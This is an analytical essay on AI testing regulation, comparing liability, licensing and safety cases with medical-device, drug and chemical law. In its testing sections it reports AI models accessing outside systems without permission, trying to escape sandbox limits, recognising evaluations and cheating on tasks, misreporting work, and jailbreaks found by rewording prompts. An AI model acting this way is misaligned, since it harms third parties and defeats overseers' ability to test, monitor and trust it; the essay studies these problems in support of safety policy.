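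Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model that could cause $100 billion of harm, and victims would have a 50% chance of tracing the harm and suing. Because the developer can lose no more than its assets, and has only a 50% chance of losing them, it will be as careful as if the harm were $5 billion. A test that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand is worth $100 million to society but only $5 million to the developer, so the developer skips it.

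The weakness of regulation in Shavell's model is that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average. Safe companies then spend too much on safety and dangerous ones too little. Regulation is better than liability if companies would often escape paying for harm or if they are much alike. Otherwise, liability is better. Using both is usually better still, and the required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone because liability pushes the riskier companies beyond it. When companies have very little fear of having to pay, liability adds nothing, and only the required standard affects how much they spend on safety.

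These conditions favour liability for some AI harms and requirements set in advance for others. Lawsuits are a real threat to the triage supplier, and hospitals and suppliers vary a great deal, so liability can provide much of the incentive to invest in safety there. The virus is closer to the $100 billion example, and the handful of frontier developers resemble one another more than ten thousand users of hiring software do. Both points favour a requirement in advance. The developer's better knowledge would normally favour liability, but it may have little of that knowledge before it tests a new model.

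Dividing liability between the companies may not help much. Tsoy finds that if a law moves part of the existing liability from the downstream companies to the developer, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the developer charges higher fees to cover its new costs. This assumes that the companies can pay and can negotiate over safety work as well as price. Either assumption could fail for the triage supplier. If one serious accident would bankrupt it, making the much richer developer share the liability could change safety investment quite a lot.

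### Combining a required test with liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a developer that chooses how novel to make its product and whether to test it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. More novel products are more useful but less predictable, and most of any harm falls on people other than the developer.

In their model, official approval alone does not stop the developer from choosing designs that are too risky. The regulator can block the worst products, but other people bear most of the harm from those that pass. Full liability solves this problem because the developer then pays for all the harm. But limited liability undermines this solution, because the developer can lose no more than its revenue.

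Suppose a product would earn $100 million and has a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so nobody should release it untested. But if liability is capped at revenue, the developer expects to pay only $10 million and releases it at once. Now suppose the law requires a trial first. If the trial reveals the harm, the developer knows a full release would cost it all of its revenue, so it withdraws the product without an order from a regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a required test plus limited liability comes close to the best possible outcome, provided the test is short compared with the product's life. For plainly safe products, the test wastes time.

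A later version of the paper, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), changes the main result. It allows developers to be more optimistic about the dangers than the rest of society, in which case even unlimited liability can fail. If the developer in the example believes that the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, it expects to pay $50 million and releases the product untested. The regulator can't correct for this with a tax, because it doesn't know what the developer really believes and the developer has reason to pretend to be worried.

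Their new recommendation is close to a licensing system. The regulator first decides whether a product may go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial results to allow or refuse a wider release. In the earlier paper, approval alone failed to correct developers' design choices. The benchmark version of the new model leaves those choices out because the product is already designed, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. If developers both underestimate the danger and choose how much risk to build in, there is still a good case for combining approval with liability. Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, which would leave victims relying even more on the developer's own assets.

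In both versions, testing means a limited release, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. This is a sensible way to find harms that show up in ordinary use, such as a chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus. A trial with 5,000 users will probably include nobody who tries to make one, and if someone does try, the trial itself could cause the disaster. The required test for that danger has to take place in a laboratory, and the developer or the government must decide what to look for.

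### More safety investment may not mean more testing

All of these models except the two by Guerreiro and colleagues are about investment in safety or care, which could mean extra training, better data or filters on the product. Testing is only part of that investment, so a company could spend heavily on safety training and hardly check whether it had worked.

The models also treat safety as a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly. In practice, someone has to test a product to find out whether it meets a floor, so a downstream floor would lead to a good deal of downstream testing. In the worked example with a floor of 0.4, every product would pass its test while the upstream company did no safety work, so the law would look completely successful if judged by the share of products tested.

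The results depend just as much on perfect enforcement. Under the same floor, the downstream company earns 0.04 if it obeys, but if it could cheat without getting caught, it would add only 0.25 and earn 0.0625. An upstream company that foresaw the cheating would go back to investing 0.25, and the law would change nothing. If it instead trusted the law to work, it would still invest nothing, and the product would end up at 0.25, half as safe as with no law. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that regulators can miss most of the violations in the cases they review, so developers should probably not assume that downstream companies have done the safety work the law requires.

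## What a test of the model can show and what depends on the use

The economic models treat safety as a number that a regulator can measure for an AI model or product. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for most dangers a model has no such number, because nobody can meaningfully ask whether it is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. If they are right, a rule that makes developers test models without considering their use will miss much of the danger.

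### One email, two outcomes

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Suppose an email tells an employee that her project's deadline has moved to Friday and that she can find the new schedule at a link. The same email is ordinary office work if the link leads to the schedule, but part of a crime if it leads to a page that steals her password. The model that wrote the email had no access to the page, so it could not distinguish the two cases. To ensure that its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

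Other kinds of misuse have the same problem. A model has no information about whether an essay question is somebody's homework. A propagandist could use even a model that refused every request for false information, by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

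They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which are much better evidence of the user's intent than any single request. Requiring the model to pass a test would produce neither defence. A use-based rule does little better, because it relies on conformity assessments that criminals won't submit to. A conduct rule does cover phishing, but enforcing it depends on the police finding the person responsible.

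Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine who has consented. They add that a developer can still make its model refuse to generate any nudity, because users lose far less from that than from a model that won't write emails.

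Narayanan and Kapoor's concession in a footnote weakens their argument about weapons, because it means that a developer can sometimes deal with misuse inside the model even if the model can't tell good requests from bad ones, as long as few people need what it refuses. They say that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Certainty may require that, but Anthropic's limits on biology tasks, which researchers can apply to have loosened, probably remove some of the danger while blocking only a little legitimate work.

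### What a model carries into every product

O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, which argues that developers can sometimes improve safety by changing the model itself. Some of a model's properties, such as the ability to explain how to modify a virus, skill at hacking, or a tendency to deceive, carry over to every product built on it unless the builder adds something to prevent this.

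Testers can measure abilities like these without knowing what anyone will build with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, among other areas. According to the trade association techUK, the report puts models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level.

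A high score for knowledge does not prove that a novice with the model could make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an OpenAI study in which some people looked for information about biological threats with a language model and others used only the internet. They thought the comparison with the internet was an improvement on earlier work, but an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the study did not examine whether a model could help someone obtain these. Low scores are more informative. If skilled testers cannot get a model to help with the hard steps, a hospital's version of it probably won't help with them either.

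Even then, a second model might supply what the first one lacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that acts very capably on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has the dangerous knowledge. Each might pass a test separately, but the two could be a serious risk together. A rule that requires testing models one at a time would miss this risk, whereas a rule for companies could require the developer to test the combination.

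Deception is a different problem, because the user may be its victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such faults mostly form during training, and that users can rarely detect them or do much about them. They think it makes little sense to rely on a use-based rule when a model might blackmail or defraud its own users. In a milder case, the triage assistant might falsely report that it had checked a patient's allergies. The supplier could catch this by comparing the report with the hospital's records of what the assistant looked up, but every other company that built on the model would have to find the same fault for itself.

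Mythos 5, which took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July test, illustrates how much depends on the developer. Anthropic disclosed in a September 2026 alignment assessment that it had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The second version's training left these tasks out. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and the company's tests showed only a small difference in behaviour between the two.

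The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a later experiment, the company scored models from 1 to 10 on how badly they bent evidence or rules to justify their actions. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8. Customers could not have known about the omission or reversed it.

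Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless agree with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". The two views are largely compatible, because one bad property can make a model dangerous in every product, but some products may still be unsafe after that property is removed.

### Where testers can find each harm

In practice, a lawmaker therefore has to ask who could find a particular harm, and when. The table sorts the main kinds of harm by the earliest point at which a test could reasonably be expected to find them.

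| Where a test can find the harm | Examples | Who can test for it | Rule most likely to require the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model alone | Help with weapons, skill at hacking, a tendency to deceive | The developer, or an outsider with good access | Model-based |
| In the finished product | A triage assistant that misses heart attacks or fails when a reading is blank | The supplier | Use-based |
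| Only in real use | Nurses who stop looking at low-ranked patients; phishing | The hospital, or whoever runs the model and can see the requests | Use-based, if it requires monitoring after sale |
| During training, testing and internal use | A model that leaves its test environment; sabotage of the developer's own systems | The developer | Entity-based, or model-based if it covers internal use |

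Some harms belong in several rows. A general-purpose model may favour certain names, the company that builds a hiring tool with it may make this worse by setting a strict cut-off score, and recruiters may then ignore every applicant below the cut-off. A developer's test could find the model's bias and an audit of the tool could find the problem with the cut-off, but only someone who watched the recruiters would find that they ignored those applicants. The law could require all three checks, although the developer would have to guess which of the model's many possible biases mattered.

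Many cases fall in the third row. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The operations used models that Anthropic had already tested and released. A model-based rule could require developers to keep looking for such misuse, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see what people do with their copies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover companies that run someone else's open model for customers, but not a criminal who runs it on his own machine.

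### Test scores without a theory

A tester who checks the right thing can still get a misleading result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at any lower speed, because they know which forces and materials determine the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a large model answers as it does. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may therefore accept the next one because of a factor the testers never thought to vary.

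Models can also get good scores through shortcuts. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a program that seemed to have learned to classify images extremely well. Its designer had taken the images from two databases, one slower than the other, and the program was classifying each image by how long it took to arrive. Despite its good score, it would have been useless on images from anywhere else.

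Stanovsky and colleagues tested how much safety scores change with the form of a prompt. They gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark, each in 20 slightly different forms. They varied details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the introduction, but left the request itself alone. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5% between the best and worst forms, equivalent to about eight of the 160 requests. For Mixtral 8x7B, it differed by as much as 20%.

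These were fairly small models, and another AI model graded the 35,200 answers, so the figures may not apply to today's most capable models. But even a small gap can matter a great deal if someone searches for it. Suppose a model refuses a request in 95% of its possible wordings. A tester who tries one wording will usually pass the model. An attacker who tries 20, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A rule aimed at severe misuse should therefore be based on how hard it is to get the worst answer. Europe's code takes this approach, but China's pass rates do not.

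Tests can sometimes predict results without a causal theory, so Stanovsky and colleagues go too far if they mean that such tests never can. Doctors often rely on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because patients in the trials resembled the patients who take the drugs later. The triage supplier can test its assistant in a similar way, on a random sample of a hospital's past cases. The result should be a decent guide to next month's cases at the same hospital, although it may not hold in a flu epidemic or after the developer changes the model. This is an advantage of use-based rules, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot draw a random sample of everything people will ask of it.

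Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators stop relying on benchmarks and sort applications into two tiers. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human expert to stay involved, and auditors would check what the system did in practice. Lower-risk applications would carry warnings. This could work quite well for triage if the nurses keep paying attention, which Stanovsky and colleagues treat as a subject for research. It would do nothing about the virus, because the human in charge of the model in that case is the attacker.

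### Models that recognise tests

A test also becomes less useful if the thing being tested behaves differently during the test. This does not require much intelligence. Korzekwa recounts an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose again anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

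Today's models often write in their reasoning that they think they are in a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real use, contrary to the worry that models behave unusually well when they think they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made it do much better, and telling it a false purpose for the test made it do much worse.

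A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. The results may also conflict less with OpenAI's findings than they seem to, because the added line revealed what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test.

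Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other tasks that peralice's group had built to catch cheating, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed for that purpose. One such task is weak evidence, but a regulator who saw only the results from the purpose-built tasks could have judged the model far too favorably.

A model that recognises a test can therefore score too high or too low, so a regulator can't correct for this by marking every model down. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use, and a model-based rule could sensibly require this. But developers can measure the gap only once people are using a model, so the first release would still depend on an uncorrected score. Under a use-based rule, a supplier can replay real cases from the hospital, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario.

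OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring matters more when tests are unreliable, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

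### Harm before release

Most of the rules described so far treat release as the point when danger to the public begins. Korzekwa objected in 2023 that an advanced AI system could do serious harm while its developer was still building and testing it, whereas a faulty brake line threatens nobody until the car is on the road. He thought ordinary product safety rules could still be useful alongside other measures. At the time, he had to rely mostly on argument and small examples from research.

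Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises of the kind the company regularly runs before releasing a model. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake by the company's testing partner had left it connected. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal in such tests. One of the four models was for internal research only.

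Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then considered them closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It has since changed its mind. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model stopped during the actual incident after realising that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

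Anthropic's checks before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but it describes finding every failure before deployment as an "unsolved problem". Mythos 5 was also reckless in simulated programming and data work, where it tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did, so better training may well have helped.

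Anthropic also took until August to find the earliest incident, which dates from January 2026. An initial search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. A much larger search, of roughly 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. The evaluator METR is now investigating independently, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

A duty that begins with a sale or a listed use would not have covered these tests. The triage supplier and its hospital had no part in them and could not have stopped them. A model-based rule that requires only a good result before release has nearly the same gap, because the harm happened while the developer was testing the model. Europe's exemption for research may widen the gap. A conduct rule does somewhat better, since breaking into computers is illegal and the company is easy to sue. But the victims first have to find out who broke in, and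 in these cases Anthropic notified them.

A rule that covers work before release could require developers to isolate their tests properly and monitor them as they run. Anthropic has since adopted monitors that halt a test or training run if the model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set conditions for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. An entity-based rule could make such precautions compulsory for every large developer. It could also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the theft of a secret training method. A model-based rule could also cover the tests, but its duties would have to begin during training, before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

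## Whether required testing leads to more safety research

Anthropic's pre-release checks missed reckless behavior in Mythos 5 because they did not include the kind of exercise that elicits it. Repeating the same checks would not have helped. Somebody had to design a new exercise, and that work counts as research because other people can use the exercise later. A law can require testing fairly easily, but it can only encourage research, because nobody can promise a discovery by a legal deadline.

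### How a requirement can add research

A company that has to test every model before release has a reason to look for a better test. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the law requires a $2 million study of whether each model helps novices with dangerous biology. Together they would spend $40 million a year. A new method that halved the cost would save them $20 million a year, so spending $10 million to develop it would pay off in six months. If only one developer ran the study, voluntarily, the method would save $4 million a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself. It might be out of date by then.

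But the companies save this money whether or not the new method is more accurate, and they benefit even more from an easy test than from a cheap one, so demand leads to better science only if somebody rejects weak tests. Europe's code of practice gives the AI Office some basis for doing so, because it requires testers to guard against models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Nobody has a fully reliable way to guard against this yet, so a developer that had to convince the office would have to work on the problem.

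A developer that invents a good test gets only part of the benefit, because competitors can copy it. This is the usual reason companies do less research than would be best for everyone. Publishing a test makes it easier to copy, which hurts the inventor but helps everyone else. But Europe's model reports, which contain the most detail about methods, are confidential, so outside researchers cannot build on them. The EU's AI Office could still compare several developers' methods and recommend the best.

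Required testing could help independent evaluators a lot by giving them paying clients every year. They could then hire specialists and use a new method on all of their clients' models. A non-profit that tests models when developers invite it cannot easily plan its work. Ziosi and colleagues think that a strong system for verifying companies' claims would also help lawmakers make better decisions in the coming years. But the benefit to research depends on what the law makes companies buy. Illinois's compliance audits will mostly create work for people who can compare a company's records with its promises, and who will rarely be the people developing a better virology test.

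### How a requirement can crowd research out

Required tests can also take researchers away from research. Suppose a developer's safety team has 20 people, or 240 person-months a year, and a full set of tests takes eight of them a month. Testing four major models a year would take 32 person-months, about 13% of the team's time. If the law also required full tests of 16 minor updates, the total would be 160 person-months, or two thirds. The developer could hire more people, but few are qualified to test for biological risks, and some of the new staff would come from universities or outside evaluators. A law that requires thorough tests of a few models may therefore leave more time for research than one that requires the same tests for every update.

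A fixed list of required tests changes which projects a company will pay for. The company funds the tests on the list automatically, but a researcher who wants to study whether two models that are harmless on their own could be dangerous together has to persuade a manager to fund work that no regulator has asked for.

Fear of liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and from publishing what they find. This does wider harm in research than in testing, because other developers cannot learn from a discovery that is kept secret. The fear does not always prevent publication, however. Anthropic published a detailed account of how one of its training choices had probably made Mythos 5 worse, although anyone suing the company could use it.

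### Fixed rules and safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers under specific rules "lack incentives to develop safety practices beyond what is codified". Such rules were once normal in energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said that companies were following design rules without properly assessing whether the whole system was safe. Several industries adopted the safety case, the kind of structured argument that California now requires for driverless cars. Some nuclear and railway regulators, for example, must approve a company's safety case before granting a licence.

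A safety case has to state a goal, argue that the system meets it, support the argument with evidence and specify the conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative one for a frontier model. Its goal is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer would have to argue from what the model can do, because relying on accident counts would require about 30 million years of use without such an event to reach 95% confidence. To address the risk that the model helps untrained people make a virus, the developer might show that it fails to help at the steps where they usually fail. The developer would also have to defend the assumption that users will not make the model much more capable with better tools or extra training. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvements in tools and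 prompting, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

Requiring a developer to argue that its system is safe could lead to research, because the developer would have to address every weak step in the argument. If the rule is instead a fixed list of tests, the developer has met it once it has run them, even if the list omits the most important test.

The pressure on developers grows as models improve. Once a model is clearly capable of causing serious harm, its developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. This already applies to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that learning how would take significant research. A regulator that insisted on a convincing argument would give developers a strong commercial reason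 to pay for that research. If the regulator accepted a poor argument, the developer would produce a long document that did little for the public.

Poor reviews are a real danger. Each safety case needs its own expert judgement, and the case may be too long, technical or secret for outsiders to check whether the regulator judged it well. A regulator that never writes its own technical rules may also come to depend on the companies for its knowledge. Some engineers have criticised safety cases in other industries for giving a false sense of assurance. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but nobody has measured whether safety cases lead to more research.

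The approach suits frontier developers better than most companies that use AI. There are few frontier developers, they can afford the work, and they know more about their models than any regulator does. New York's consumer department could hardly read a separate argument from every employer that uses hiring software, so a fixed calculation makes more sense for hiring software.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

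There is better data on medical devices, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types of device and not others. Devices in the strictest of its three classes generally need premarket approval, which costs a company about $75 million on average. Devices in the middle class usually take the 510(k) route, which costs about $24 million. Both figures come from a survey of mostly young companies. Devices in the lightest class generally need only registration.

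Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device (such as soft contact lenses) that the FDA moved from the strictest class to the middle one, and 56 (such as ventilator tubing) that it moved from the middle class to the lightest. Rogers compared them with similar devices whose class did not change, using several decades of patents, FDA records and injury reports.

| What changed | Strictest to middle class | Middle to lightest class |
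|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up by at least 140% | Up by 62%, though not significantly in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to the device | Up sharply, from a very low level | Up by 72% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down by 61% to 71% |
| Patents that mention safety | No reliable change | The chance of at least one in a year roughly doubled |

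When a type of device leaves the strictest class, the increase in its patents is equivalent to going from eight a year to at least 19. This supports critics who say approval rules hold back innovation. But explicit mentions of safety are rare in these patents, and Rogers found no reliable sign that safety research grew too.

The devices that the FDA almost entirely stopped reviewing became safer, and their makers seem to have worked harder on safety. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, companies with FDA clearance could often use it as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when the FDA stopped reviewing their devices. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, increased their safety patents much more than small ones did. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost this defence, and the devices did not become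 safer.

The patent result is weaker evidence than it seems. Rogers recorded whether a type of device had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year. If companies file 62% more patents of every kind, the chance that at least one mentions safety rises even if inventors care no more about safety than before, and this could account for a good part of the doubling. The fall in hospitalisations is better evidence of a real change. The FDA deregulated devices that it already considered relatively safe, so the study does not show what would happen if it stopped reviewing pacemakers.

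The effect also depended on the device's age. Rogers estimates that moving a device from the strictest class to the middle one tends to make it safer only if the device has been around for more than about 30 years. For the move to the lightest class, the figure is about 63 years. Both figures are approximate because they come from a fitted line. A sensible explanation is that when a device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so tests before sale reveal a lot. Chatbots built on general-purpose models are also new, having been in wide use for four years.

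### How much testing is worth requiring

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open blocked arteries. Between 2004 and 2013, a company could sell a stent in the EU after showing that it was safe and performed as intended. In the United States, the company also had to show that the stent was effective, which usually required a large clinical trial.

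European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, while American doctors could choose from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, with 280 patients on average, while 85% of those with FDA approval had a published trial, with 1,313 patients on average.

Grennan and Town tested whether the extra trials taught doctors anything by looking at European hospitals' use of stents that were then in American trials. Use of these stents became steadier over the following months and rose on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning which ones worked. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern, although doctors had been about equally unsure of both groups at the start. European doctors learned almost nothing from using the products, because nobody systematically recorded which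 stent each patient received and how the patient did afterwards.

These trials tested particular products, but their results benefited people who had not paid for them. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had required as little testing as Europe, patients and companies in Europe would have lost 6.4% of the benefit they got from stents. They also estimate that the best policy was to require trials 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, which is close to what the FDA required. The extra months add about $26 million per stent product, at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month.

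In a post for the London School of Economics, they warn against generalizing these results to other products. The study also covers only the value of evidence about effectiveness, because both regions required evidence of safety. Still, it shows that companies can test too little when testing isn't required, and that doctors value independent evidence enough to change what they use.

### Two laws on chemicals

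Chemicals provide the clearest comparison of how much testing two rules produce. The 1976 US law did not require companies to test a chemical before selling it. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests of a chemical already on the market, it had to show that the existing data were insufficient. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were exposed.

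About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. According to *Toxic Substances* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals 14 years after the law passed. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) reports that the EPA had required tests for about 200 chemicals, or seven a year. Each rule took two to ten years to finish. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013), a renewed effort after 2009 added 34 chemicals in about four years, which is only slightly faster. Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests in 2016.

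The EPA also tried voluntary programmes. It asked companies to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced in large amounts, and they agreed to do so for all but about 300. In a smaller programme on chemicals that children encounter, companies cooperated less once the EPA asked for more. The EPA decided that five of the first 11 chemicals it reviewed needed further study, but by mid-2007 a company had agreed to do the work for only one of them.

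Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023), a report by the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, covers 12,439 substances.

Registering a substance does not always require a new test. Across all the types of data in the report, companies relied on an experiment in about 31% of cases, used results from a similar substance in about 23%, and were not legally required to provide data in 29%. More than half of the experiments dated from before 2009, so REACH often led companies to disclose old results rather than generate new ones. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026) gives very similar shares for data up to July 2025.

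REACH clearly produced more testing than the EPA did, even after roughly allowing for results that predate the law. More than half of the 12,439 substances, or over 6,000, had a reliable experiment on short-term poisoning, and companies had done about 70% of those experiments before REACH. If the same proportion applies to substances, the law led to new tests of perhaps 1,900 substances for this one hazard in 13 years. The EPA's total after 28 years was about 560, including some 360 testing agreements that it negotiated with companies.

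It also spread new methods, although it probably produced few of them. In 2016 and 2017 the EU changed REACH so that companies had to try tests on cells or tissue in a dish before testing for skin and eye damage or skin allergies on animals. In the database, such methods make up about half of the skin and eye irritation studies since 1990, but about 90% of those from the three years before the report. Fixed rules therefore don't always keep companies using old methods. A regulator that updates its rules can move a whole industry to a better test within a few years, if someone has already developed and checked the test.

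ECHA also makes registration data available to scientists who develop alternatives to animal tests, and has helped develop free software that predicts a chemical's hazards from data on other chemicals. The software has more than 30,000 users. This is the strongest example in any of these industries of required test results being used in research.

Testing requirements are weakest where companies can use results from similar substances instead of running a test. ECHA warns that companies' reasons for avoiding a test often fail to meet the legal requirements, and its checks have forced some of them to run the missing tests. AI developers also avoid tests when they reuse an assessment of a similar model, as Europe's code sometimes allows. Only a regulator with enough staff to check these claims can tell which are justified.

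ChemRadar reports 889 registrations of new substances that need hazard data in the three years to 2022, and 424 in the next three. The cost of testing may have discouraged some companies, but the main requirements had been in place for years before this fall, so it could equally be due to the state of the chemical industry.

### The 1962 law on medicines

American drug companies already had to show that a new medicine was safe before they could sell it. In 1962, soon after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked.

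Peltzman (1973) found that after this change, patients wasted less money on useless drugs, but companies introduced far fewer new drugs, so patients missed out on some that would have helped. Using experts' ratings to estimate the drugs' value, Peltzman concluded that the loss was much larger than the gain, and estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all spending on medicines.

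The FDA replied that the number of new drugs was falling because researchers were running out of promising ideas. Critics pointed out that the number fell more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world, which a shortage of ideas would not explain. Defenders of the law also thought the number of new drugs was the wrong measure. According to *The Drug Regulatory System of the United States Food and Drug Administration*, the law made manufacturers much more accountable by raising the standard of clinical testing. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website says policymakers received studies like Peltzman's coldly. It also concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too easily, because the risks and benefits are uncertain and people value them differently.

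Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs. But it also made companies do more research on whether each drug they developed worked, so the total amount of such research did not necessarily fall. Patients clearly lose something when a drug they need never arrives. With AI, people who think frontier models are appearing faster than anyone can understand them would regard some delay as a benefit, because it gives safety research time to catch up.

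### What carries over to AI

A drug is the same molecule ten years after approval, so a good trial stays useful for as long as doctors prescribe it. A frontier model may have a successor within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and both models would probably be out of date before an extra 16 months of trials ended. Most results about one model soon lose their value, but a good method can still work on the next. So if the aim is research, it is more important for AI developers to publish how they tested a model than what it scored, whereas with stents, doctors needed the results themselves.

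A drug also has a list of approved uses, so the FDA knows what a trial should measure. For a general-purpose model, deciding what to measure is a large part of the research. A requirement copied from medicine would work well for the triage assistant, which has one purpose and patients whose outcomes the hospital can follow, but it would be less useful for finding an ability that nobody expected. Safety cases are more promising for finding such abilities, because the developer has to explain why its tests were the right ones.

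Learning from ordinary use should be easier with AI than it was with stents, because a developer that hosts its own model can look for failures across millions of conversations. Grennan and Town calculate that if ordinary use had taught European doctors as much as trials did, at no extra cost, stents would have been worth 15% to 18% more to society. Learning from use could bring a similar benefit for common faults in AI models, such as wrong medical answers, but developers could not responsibly wait to learn that way whether a model helps someone make a virus.

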